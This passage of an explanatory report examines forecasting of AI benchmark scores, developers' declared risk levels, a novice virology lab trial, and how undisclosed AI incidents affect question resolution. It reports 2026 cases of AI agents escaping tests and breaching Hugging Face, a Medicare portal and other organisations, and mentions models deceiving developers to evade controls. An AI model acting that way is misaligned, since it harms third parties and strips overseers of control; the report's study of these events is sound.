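| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath were close partly because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, so the median forecast from people who had already answered was too low within weeks. Judging by AI Futures Project's leaderboard figures, about two-thirds of participants answered after the announcement, when they knew the score had jumped.

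The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, the test most directly relevant to misuse, and part of it came from a wrong starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 percentage points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% instead of 62%, halving the error.

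Even a fixed test needs rules about what counts as a score. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, explains in Planned Obsolescence that the final Cybench figure comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks. Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the original 40 tasks. On the full set, the model would have scored 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task. Both scores fall in the same range in Manifold's matching prediction market, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, so the missing task could not have changed which answer won.

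On SWE-bench Verified, the rules about which scores count mattered more. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it as the best score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. They accept only one attempt, since a human engineer can't usually check five answers against the test's scoring program and submit the best. A forecaster could therefore predict the next model's capability exactly and still get the score wrong by misjudging which test conditions the organisers would accept.

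### OpenAI's risk levels in the 2025 survey

The survey's organisers also asked whether OpenAI would report a higher pre-safeguard risk level in each of four categories by the end of 2025. Binksmith and colleagues give the starting levels for the reference model, o1-preview, as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, but Epoch AI reports the reverse, and OpenAI's own documents support Epoch. OpenAI's o1 system card lists chemical and biological threats as "Medium (same as o1-preview)". The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* lists cybersecurity and model autonomy as Low, and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* still rates the next model Low on cybersecurity.

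The mix-up could have affected answers if respondents saw it. Someone who thought cybersecurity was already at Medium would have answered close to 100% when asked whether it would reach Medium. The median answer was 60%, so most respondents probably had the correct level in mind.

Two of the questions were resolved early. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium on model autonomy, then rated its research agent, deep research, Medium on cybersecurity. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, five weeks after the survey closed. Under a constant hazard rate, a 60% chance of a rise over the rest of the year implies only about a 9% chance of one in the first five weeks. That suggests the median was too low, but the Brier score is the same whether the rise comes in February or December.

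The persuasion question was annulled because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and moved the issue to other policies, such as limits on the use of its tools in political campaigns. The median forecast for a rise to High had been 40%. Unlike an annulment caused by missing data, this one resulted from a decision by the company whose behaviour people were forecasting. If companies tended to drop categories that were about to reach High, the remaining questions would make rises look rarer than if those categories had been kept. This single case is not evidence that OpenAI dropped the category for that reason.

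### Disagreement over the CBRN result

The same change to the framework nearly voided the CBRN question. The new version still tracks biological and chemical capabilities but moves nuclear and radiological ones to a separate list of research categories. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues therefore expected the question to resolve as ambiguous. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, its first product classed as High for biological risk, and the survey's final results count the question as Yes.

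Metaculus had copied the question and handled it differently. It resolved the cybersecurity and autonomy questions Yes, but *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* was still unresolved in July 2026, six months after the deadline. The forecast stood at 10%, down from 40% among nine forecasters a year earlier. It fell after OpenAI had declared High in biology, so the forecasters were more likely betting that the changed category would keep the question from resolving Yes than expressing a view about AI.

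The survey's average Brier score depends on this ruling. With the CBRN question resolved as Yes, the three scored questions average 0.26, as calculated earlier, which is slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. If the organisers had annulled the CBRN question, the same forecasts would have averaged 0.14, clearly better than forecasting 50%.

Even without the dispute, three questions provide very little evidence. If the true chances were exactly the medians of 60%, 30% and 65%, and the outcomes were independent, the expected average score would be about 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A score of 0.26 is therefore ordinary for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. All three outcomes also depended on one company's models and on how its staff interpreted its own framework, so they provide less evidence than three independent questions would.

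Epoch AI concludes that the CBRN forecasters underestimated how much language models could help people without expertise to create biological threats. OpenAI's own claim was weaker. The company defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but its *ChatGPT agent* explains that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and chose the level as a precaution. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) nevertheless reported the classification as meaning that the model can give novices such help. A forecaster could therefore have failed to predict the declaration even if they correctly expected that models would not help novices in 2025.

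The survey for 2026 seems to avoid the problem by leaving out declared risk levels. AI Futures Project's announcement mentions benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, but not risk levels. One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks, and another is about whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Both run to the end of the year. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* considered 170 to 175 the most likely range, with a probability of 29%.

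Questions about declared levels are still open elsewhere, but they have few participants. Manifold's market on which High threshold a model will reach first uses the definitions from 19 December 2023, so a change to OpenAI's framework can't void it. But OpenAI no longer rates its models against those definitions, and the market's creator has to judge whether a model meets them.

### The laboratory trial with novices

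An experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, came closer to measuring the help that OpenAI was unsure about. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus commonly used in research. All the novices could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use the language models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

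Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three tasks. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
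| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people without language models and four among 77 with them. Chance strongly affects such small counts, but the trial is much stronger evidence against the forecast for people with language models than against the one for people without them. If the true success rate without language models had been 12%, as forecast, five or fewer successes would still occur about 9% of the time, so that forecast may have been accurate. If the true rate with them had been the forecast 27%, the chance of four or fewer would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would be only about 0.4%.

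The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit from language models. A rough 95% interval for their effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. Someone who expected an improvement from 6% to 10% has no reason to change their mind, but an effect of 15 points, the gap between the median forecasts, is very unlikely.

Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the statistical support for this is weak. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups do not really differ, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the language-model forecast and 0.18 for the other forecast. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.24 and 0.73. The three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of random resamplings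 of the data. Virologists may overestimate novices because tasks they do routinely no longer seem difficult to them, but there were only 17 virologists, so the gap could also be partly chance.

The results greatly surprised the forecasters but only slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, the median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six of them lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised theirs. One reason for the small change may be that the question covers accidental releases from laboratories, and a novice's failure is weak evidence about those.

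The estimates also moved closer together. By then, respondents had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so the agreement could reflect either. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast is that 7% of the novices with language models will succeed, with half of the forecasters between 6% and 7.5%. That range measures agreement among forecasters. Even if the true rate were 7%, a trial with 77 people per group could easily produce a result anywhere from 4% to 10%.

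Biology experts had made the opposite error about test scores. Most expected that no model would match a top team of virologists on written laboratory questions until after 2030. A forecaster who assumes that progress on written questions carries over directly to how people perform in a laboratory will predict either too late a date for the test result or too early a date for the trial result.

### Extending a trend

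Forecasters of test scores often start by extending a curve. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, its length after t months is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

where L₀ is the length today. Small changes in d have large effects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, first estimated that the length of cybersecurity task AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and new models then exceeded the revised trend too. Over two years, doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by 8, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 34.

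The first estimate may have been a fair summary of the data available when the institute made it. A curve fitted to several years of data includes slower periods, so it is late to show when progress speeds up. Fitting only the last few models shows the change sooner, but two unusually good models can make the curve far too steep.

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026 when she forecast results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. The best model then succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March the forecast already seemed "clearly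 too conservative".

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a stricter version of the same measure, the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or many of them answered the two questions without comparing the implied growth rates.

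Crowds sometimes overestimate AI progress. 143 Metaculus users predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 164 by the end of April 2026, and it reached 159. Cotra had put the top score in January at 154 and its growth at 15.5 points a year, so extending that trend would have given about the right answer. The same method would have badly underestimated scores on Epoch AI's hacking index. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* shows Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend line. An average of 37 benchmarks, like the Capabilities Index, will usually move more smoothly than a measure of one dangerous skill, but people worried about misuse mostly need forecasts of the skill.

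Safety properties can also improve more slowly than forecasters expect. In a 2021 contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. Progress fell short of the forecast only on the benchmark for *adversarial robustness*, which is how well an image classifier copes with pictures altered to fool it.

### When a test reaches its ceiling

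If percentage scores are rising, a straight-line forecast will eventually exceed 100%. For example, OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag exercises, a type of hacking competition, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, as quoted in Slashdot's *New OpenAI Models Likely Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk, Company Says*. Another rise of the same size would bring the score to 125%.

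Analysts avoid this by extending the odds, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds rose from 0.37 to 3.17, a factor of about 8.6. Another increase by the same factor would give odds of about 27, or a score of 96%, and one more would give 99.6%. The first increase added 49 percentage points and the last would add three, although the model might have improved just as much each time. When a test is this close to its ceiling, which researchers call *saturation*, a faulty task or a lucky run can matter more than the difference between two models.

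A saturated test can still show that a model has passed some minimum, but not how far beyond it the model is. Measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete have the same limit. Cotra notes that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that these would change the mix of tasks somewhat, so a forecaster has to predict a series whose later points come from partly different tasks. The rules of Manifold's question on the Epoch index address this problem by letting the resolver adjust revised scores to keep them comparable, or else close the question as ambiguous.

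Forecasters also misjudge how soon a test will saturate. On SWE-bench Verified, some survey respondents expected scores to rise quickly to a ceiling near 90%, but the best model stopped at about 81%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Later scores could be lower because the test's problems change over time, but the forecasting question resolves to at least 33%.

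### Developers' forecasts about their own models

Developers can see unpublished results and know what they are about to release, so their forecasts deserve particular attention. OpenAI has published several forecasts of its own risk levels.

| Date | OpenAI's forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Models will cross the High threshold for biology "in the near future" | OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025 |
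| June 2025 | Upcoming models will soon reach High in biology | The same release, a month later |
| December 2025 | Upcoming models are likely to reach High in cybersecurity | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 |

The February forecast appeared in the deep research system card. OpenAI executives gave the June one to Axios, according to Fortune's *OpenAI future models higher risk aiding bioweapons creation* (2025). All three came true, but they would have been hard to get wrong. None included a probability, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not say exactly when the first such model would arrive or what type it would be. A forecast that something will happen soon can't be scored until someone sets a deadline.

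The warnings are still useful to outside forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a developer will raise a level in the next six months. If developers issue a warning before 90% of rises, and also in 20% of the periods without one, a warning should lift the estimate to 60%:

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.6

Those rates are invented, and three warnings from one company are too few to estimate the real ones. But a forecaster who ignores a warning can be months off. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025), which opened on 1 July 2025, shows that one person forecast April 2026 for High in biology. OpenAI had given its second warning in June 2025 and declared that level in July, about nine months before the forecast date. The same person also forecast April 2026 for High in cybersecurity, on a question that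 opened the same day, and was about two months late.

A developer that forecasts when it will declare a risk level also chooses when to make that declaration, so an accurate forecast may not show foresight. Independent forecasters don't have this conflict of interest. In 2024, Google DeepMind had professional forecasters predict when models would pass its tests for dangerous capabilities. They had less inside knowledge, but they gained nothing by matching their forecasts to a launch schedule.

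A forecast about one developer's risk levels can't simply be applied to another's. *AI and Biological Risk* compares OpenAI's High and Critical levels with Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds, which are defined differently. It also forecasts the underlying abilities directly, estimating that AI will be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons by late 2026 and novices by early 2028. These forecasts don't depend on a company's decision to declare a risk level, but this also means that no company announcement will settle whether they were right.

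### Levels declared as a precaution

A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold has to weigh two mistakes. Let q be its probability that the model is truly that capable, L the loss it would avoid by adding safeguards to a capable model, and C the cost of those safeguards. Declaring the higher level is worthwhile when

q × L > C

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would avoid a $1 billion loss, the developer should declare the level whenever the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 5%. Suppose a forecaster expects a 50% chance that the developer's probability for the next model will exceed that threshold, and expects it to average 20% in those cases. The forecaster should then put the chance of a declaration at 50%, but the chance that the model has the capability at only a little over 10%.

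OpenAI's declared cybersecurity risk levels in 2026 follow this pattern. In December 2025, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again as a precaution. Its later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the next level, Critical. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. People can reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

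That disagreement became public in July 2026, after one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if the incident doesn't count as Critical, OpenAI needs to explain how the threshold works. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Both had seen reports of the same attack, so knowing what the model did was not enough to predict its risk level.

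On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later. The only forecaster on Metaculus' question about this level had predicted April 2027, almost eight months later.

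The cost of declaring a level can make a developer less cautious. Axios had described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. If declaring a level means delaying or restricting a product, C is much larger, and a developer guided by its own costs will want stronger evidence first. So forecasters should not assume that the low standard of proof for High will also apply to Critical. In the case of Astra, OpenAI seems to have been willing to accept some of that cost, although it still released the model to a limited group.

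Precaution also makes forecasting questions harder to resolve. Given OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level, a question about whether it would report a Critical model by 31 August 2026 would probably resolve No, but one about whether it would apply stricter controls because of possible Critical capabilities would resolve Yes. Question writers can prevent disputes by stating whether "treated as" and "cannot rule out" count as reaching a risk level.

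### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about an AI model can change the outcome, unlike a weather forecast, because the model's developer can act on it. In June 2025, OpenAI expanded its safety testing because it expected its models to reach High capability in biology. In August 2026, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and it added monitoring for risky actions. If these measures prevent an attack, an earlier forecast of the attack's probability will look too high, even if it was accurate when it was made.

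Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a developer will delay a model if a respected panel puts the chance of a serious incident at 20% or more. The chance is 30% without a delay and 5% with one. Any forecast of 20% or more therefore lowers the chance to 5%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 30%. The panel can be accurate only if the developer ignores its forecast.

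A gradual response leaves room for an accurate forecast. If the developer adds more safeguards the higher the published probability p, the true chance might be

0.30 − 0.5p

The forecast is accurate when p equals this expression, which happens at 20%. To find it, the panel has to predict how the developer will react as well as what the model can do. The 20% is also lower than the panel's forecast would be if nobody acted, so a reader who relaxes because of it would undo the response that made it accurate.

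Forecasts of declared levels can also be self-fulfilling. A company that plans as though every new model could be High will prepare the safeguards in advance, so declaring High later takes less additional work. This lowers C in the rule for declaring a level, so the company needs less evidence to declare it. OpenAI's December 2025 warning may therefore have made the February declaration more likely, regardless of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. A warning can have the opposite effect on a question with a deadline if it delays a release. For example, if the developer holds a model back until January, a question about whether it will declare a level by December resolves No.

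Question writers can remove some of this feedback. The 2025 survey's organisers asked about risk levels before safeguards, so extra safeguards alone could not change the answer, though a delay could. A panel can also publish two conditional forecasts, one assuming a delay and one assuming none, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for scenarios of AI progress. In the threshold example, it would publish 5% and 30%, and both could be right whatever the developer decided. Forecasters can also seal their answers until the question closes, which prevents the developer from reacting to them but also means they can't serve as a warning.

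## Resolving questions about undisclosed events

Forecasting platforms often ask whether an AI incident will happen, but they can only resolve the question from what has become known. A forecaster who correctly predicts an incident can therefore get a bad score if the developer has told nobody about it by the time the question closes.

### Happening and becoming known

The *disclosure probability* is the chance that an event becomes known to whoever resolves the question by the resolution date, given that it happened. If nobody reports events that didn't happen,

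P(known) = P(happens) × disclosure probability

Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that an unreleased model will break out of its test environment this year and, if it does, a 50% chance that the public will hear about it by the deadline. If the question resolves based on public reports, the right forecast is 20%. A forecaster who answers 40% can expect a Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.16.

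If the deadline passes in silence, the forecaster should lower the estimate that a break-out happened, but not to zero. Beforehand, there was a 20% chance of a hidden break-out and a 60% chance of none, so

P(happened, given silence) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 25%

Two forecasters can also agree on the public question but disagree about the event. Another forecaster might give the break-out a 25% chance and its disclosure, if it happens, an 80% chance, which also gives a 20% chance of a disclosed break-out. If none is disclosed, this forecaster's estimate that one happened falls to about 6%. A platform that asked for both numbers would reveal the difference.

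A forecaster can estimate a disclosure probability by breaking it into steps. Someone has to notice the event, decide to report it and do so in time. If these steps have chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, the disclosure probability is about 50%. It should be higher for an attack that shuts down a hospital than for a worrying score on an internal test, because the test has no victim who could complain.

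### Delays in five cases from 2026

Several incidents in 2026 have dates for both the event and its disclosure. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 9 July. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In another case, thousands of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as their noticeboard. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to them, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

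| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An incident at Google | May | Unclear | September | Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI agents use DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | By 7 September | Outside researchers |
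| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 9 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack about a week after it began and of the others after roughly three to five months. Four of the five incidents had begun by 30 June, but none was public yet. A question that closed that day and asked whether a leading developer's agent had broken into another organisation's systems would have resolved No.

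The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the company noticed it and announced it. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until four days later. A question about any attack on Hugging Face could therefore have resolved before one about an attack by OpenAI's models.

These delays matter most for events late in a question's period. If every incident took 14 weeks to become public, a question about 2026 that closed on 31 December would exclude any incident after late September. An incident equally likely to happen on any day of the year would have about a 73% chance of becoming public before the question closed.

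### Why visible delays are too short

The table can't include incidents that are still hidden, so it understates the typical delay. Suppose half of all incidents become public after two months and half after two years. Someone who studies only the past year's incidents will see none of the slow ones and calculate an average delay of two months, when the true average is 13 months. The correction for late entries in incident counts doesn't solve this problem if some incidents never become public.

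The cases were also linked. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company found the Medicare breach during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Anthropic checked more than 140,000 test runs in its own review, which it apparently began for the same reason. If one victim had not noticed an intrusion, the public might have waited much longer for at least three of the five disclosures.

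Past disclosure rates are a poor guide to future ones. OpenAI is now reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, so old incidents are more likely to surface than they were in June. New incidents may also surface faster if developers keep the monitoring they have promised. But a forecaster who estimated the disclosure probability from summer 2026 alone would be relying on a period of unusually intense searching.

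### Known to whom

The Medicare case shows that knowledge of an incident can take weeks to spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

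Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to the agency. At least 29 of those days came after OpenAI had recorded the incident. The company attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six other reports of misaligned behaviour and a framework for such reports, but didn't include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", which appears to allow delays for security reasons. Within two weeks, it was clear that the six reports were not a complete list.

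Victims may also prefer silence. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An agency has good reason to fix a vulnerable server before anyone draws attention to it, but the delay makes disclosure less likely before a forecasting question closes.

Regulators can learn of an incident before the public does. European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both notified them before making their July disclosures, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A question's criteria therefore need to specify whether the developer, the victim, a regulator or the public must know about an event for it to count.

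### Waiting longer for an answer

The simplest remedy is to ask about events up to one date and accept evidence until a later one. Suppose a developer runs a dangerous-capability test, and a forecaster sees a 40% chance of a bad result. Suppose also that 20% of bad results never become public. Of the other 80%, half become public within six months, half of the remainder in the next six months, and so on.

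| Time since the test | Disclosure probability | Right forecast for the public question | Chance of a bad result after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% | 16% | 29% |
| 12 months | 60% | 24% | 21% |
| 24 months | 75% | 30% | 14% |
| No limit | 80% | 32% | 12% |

Waiting a year instead of six months to resolve a question helps a lot, but waiting a second year helps less, and some results are never disclosed. A longer wait also delays feedback to forecasters and ties up traders' stakes on real-money markets. A platform could resolve the question provisionally after six months and correct the scores later, though traders who had already received their winnings might object.

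### Incident-reporting laws

New laws require developers to report some incidents to governments, so somebody outside the company should be more likely to know the answer. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, and the New York State Senate publishes the text of the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises them.

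| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The relevant authorities, including the Commission's AI Office |
| First deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
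| What the public gets | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2028 | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary |

Both state laws also require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, developers send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

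The state laws define a *critical safety incident* narrowly. The term covers a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to draw out that behaviour. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in this way.

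The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they would not have made OpenAI search its records sooner. If OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 12 August, 55 days after it happened, a 72-hour rule would have cut the 84-day delay to 58 days, and California's 15-day rule would have cut it to 70.

Even a prompt report may be useless to a forecasting platform, because both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services already has a portal for confidential reports (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can receive the contents, though trade secrets may be redacted.

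The yearly totals could still settle some questions. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report mentions at least one incident, a question about whether any developer reported one can resolve Yes. The report couldn't show whether the developer was OpenAI, because the information is anonymous. It covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a total of zero wouldn't prove that none happened.

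The transparency reports that both laws require may be a better source for released models. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and must not make materially false statements about that risk. But they can redact sensitive details, and the duty to publish applies only when they deploy a model. They also submit regular summaries of risks from internal use, but these stay confidential.

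A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report about DseWiki but would not say when it arrived. This confirmation could settle whether OpenAI reported the incident, but not whether it reported on time. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the formal requests for safety information that the AI Office sent on 29 August 2026. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients, so a question about who was under scrutiny would have been hard to resolve that day.

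There is also a dispute about which incidents the EU law covers. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees about ordinary tests, but says the law applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Developers who take the lawyers' view may report fewer incidents, and a forecaster could mistake this for better safety.

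Developers have reasons to dislike reporting. McGregor (2026) argues in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a US government workshop, that product liability makes it politically hard for companies to share data on accidents and malfunctions, although they need to catalogue them to improve their products. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. The fine alone is therefore a weak incentive to report something very embarrassing.

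In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) showed a 58.5% chance, based on 37 forecasters, that the US government would have a public list of AI safety incidents at the start of 2030. A question for 2030 that relies on such a list should therefore name a fallback source.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor can inspect records that a developer won't publish. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company and can watch tests as they happen. Either could confirm that a test took place, that its rules stayed the same and that the reported score matches the logs.

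Auditors can still miss rare incidents. If each of Anthropic's three breaches was confined to its own test run, an auditor who checked 1,000 of the 140,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. A 95% chance would have required checking roughly 88,000 runs. Searching for unexpected internet traffic would be much more efficient, but it would find only incidents that produced such traffic.

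The EU code, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines independent external evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An embedded evaluator may find it hard to meet this definition, since the developer controls access to the building and the systems. Even an auditor with full access won't make a question easier to resolve if they need the developer's permission to publish.

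### Confidential resolvers

A forecasting platform can resolve a question without seeing all of the evidence. The developer could show the data to an auditor bound by confidentiality, who would publish only Yes or No. This could settle whether an unreleased model exceeded a given score on a biological weapons test without revealing the test's contents.

Before it knows the result, the developer has to agree to let the question be resolved. If it can refuse afterwards, it may let only favourable answers come out, which would make its models look safer than they are. The agreement should also state what happens if the developer withdraws. Counting withdrawal as a failure would give the developer a reason to cooperate, whereas annulling the question would let it escape a bad result.

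Several answers together can reveal more than the developer intended. Seven yes-or-no questions, each chosen to halve the remaining range, can narrow a score between 0 and 100 to within one point. The resolver could avoid this by agreeing to a small, fixed set of thresholds in advance.

Outsiders can't check a confidential answer. A second resolver wouldn't help if the developer gave both the same incomplete file. Confidential resolution works best for questions about a specified test with a complete log. It works much less well for asking whether anything went wrong at a company in the past year, because the resolver would have to know where to look.

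### Results sealed in advance

A developer can also commit to a result now and reveal it later. It does this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file with that hash is practically impossible. The procedure has four steps:

- The developer writes the result in a file and adds a long random string.
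- It publishes the file's hash, with the date.
- Forecasters answer the question without seeing the file.
- On the agreed day, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare.

The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, an outsider could calculate all 101 possible hashes and see which one matched.

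A matching hash proves that the developer hasn't changed the file since publishing the hash, but the result in the file could still be false. A developer could also publish hashes of two files, one recording a pass and the other a fail, and later reveal whichever file it prefers. Registering a single hash with the platform prevents this, and an auditor who watches the test can check that the file is accurate.

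The mathematics doesn't force the developer to open the file, so the rules need a deadline and a consequence for missing it, as with a confidential resolver. If the developer never opens the file, the platform may have to annul the question or use peer-based scoring, which compares forecasters with one another.

Sealing is most useful when a result is sensitive for a limited time. A developer might seal a list of vulnerabilities that a model found and reveal it once the affected companies have fixed them. Sealing helps little with results that will always be dangerous to publish, such as instructions for making a weapon.

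### Whistleblowers

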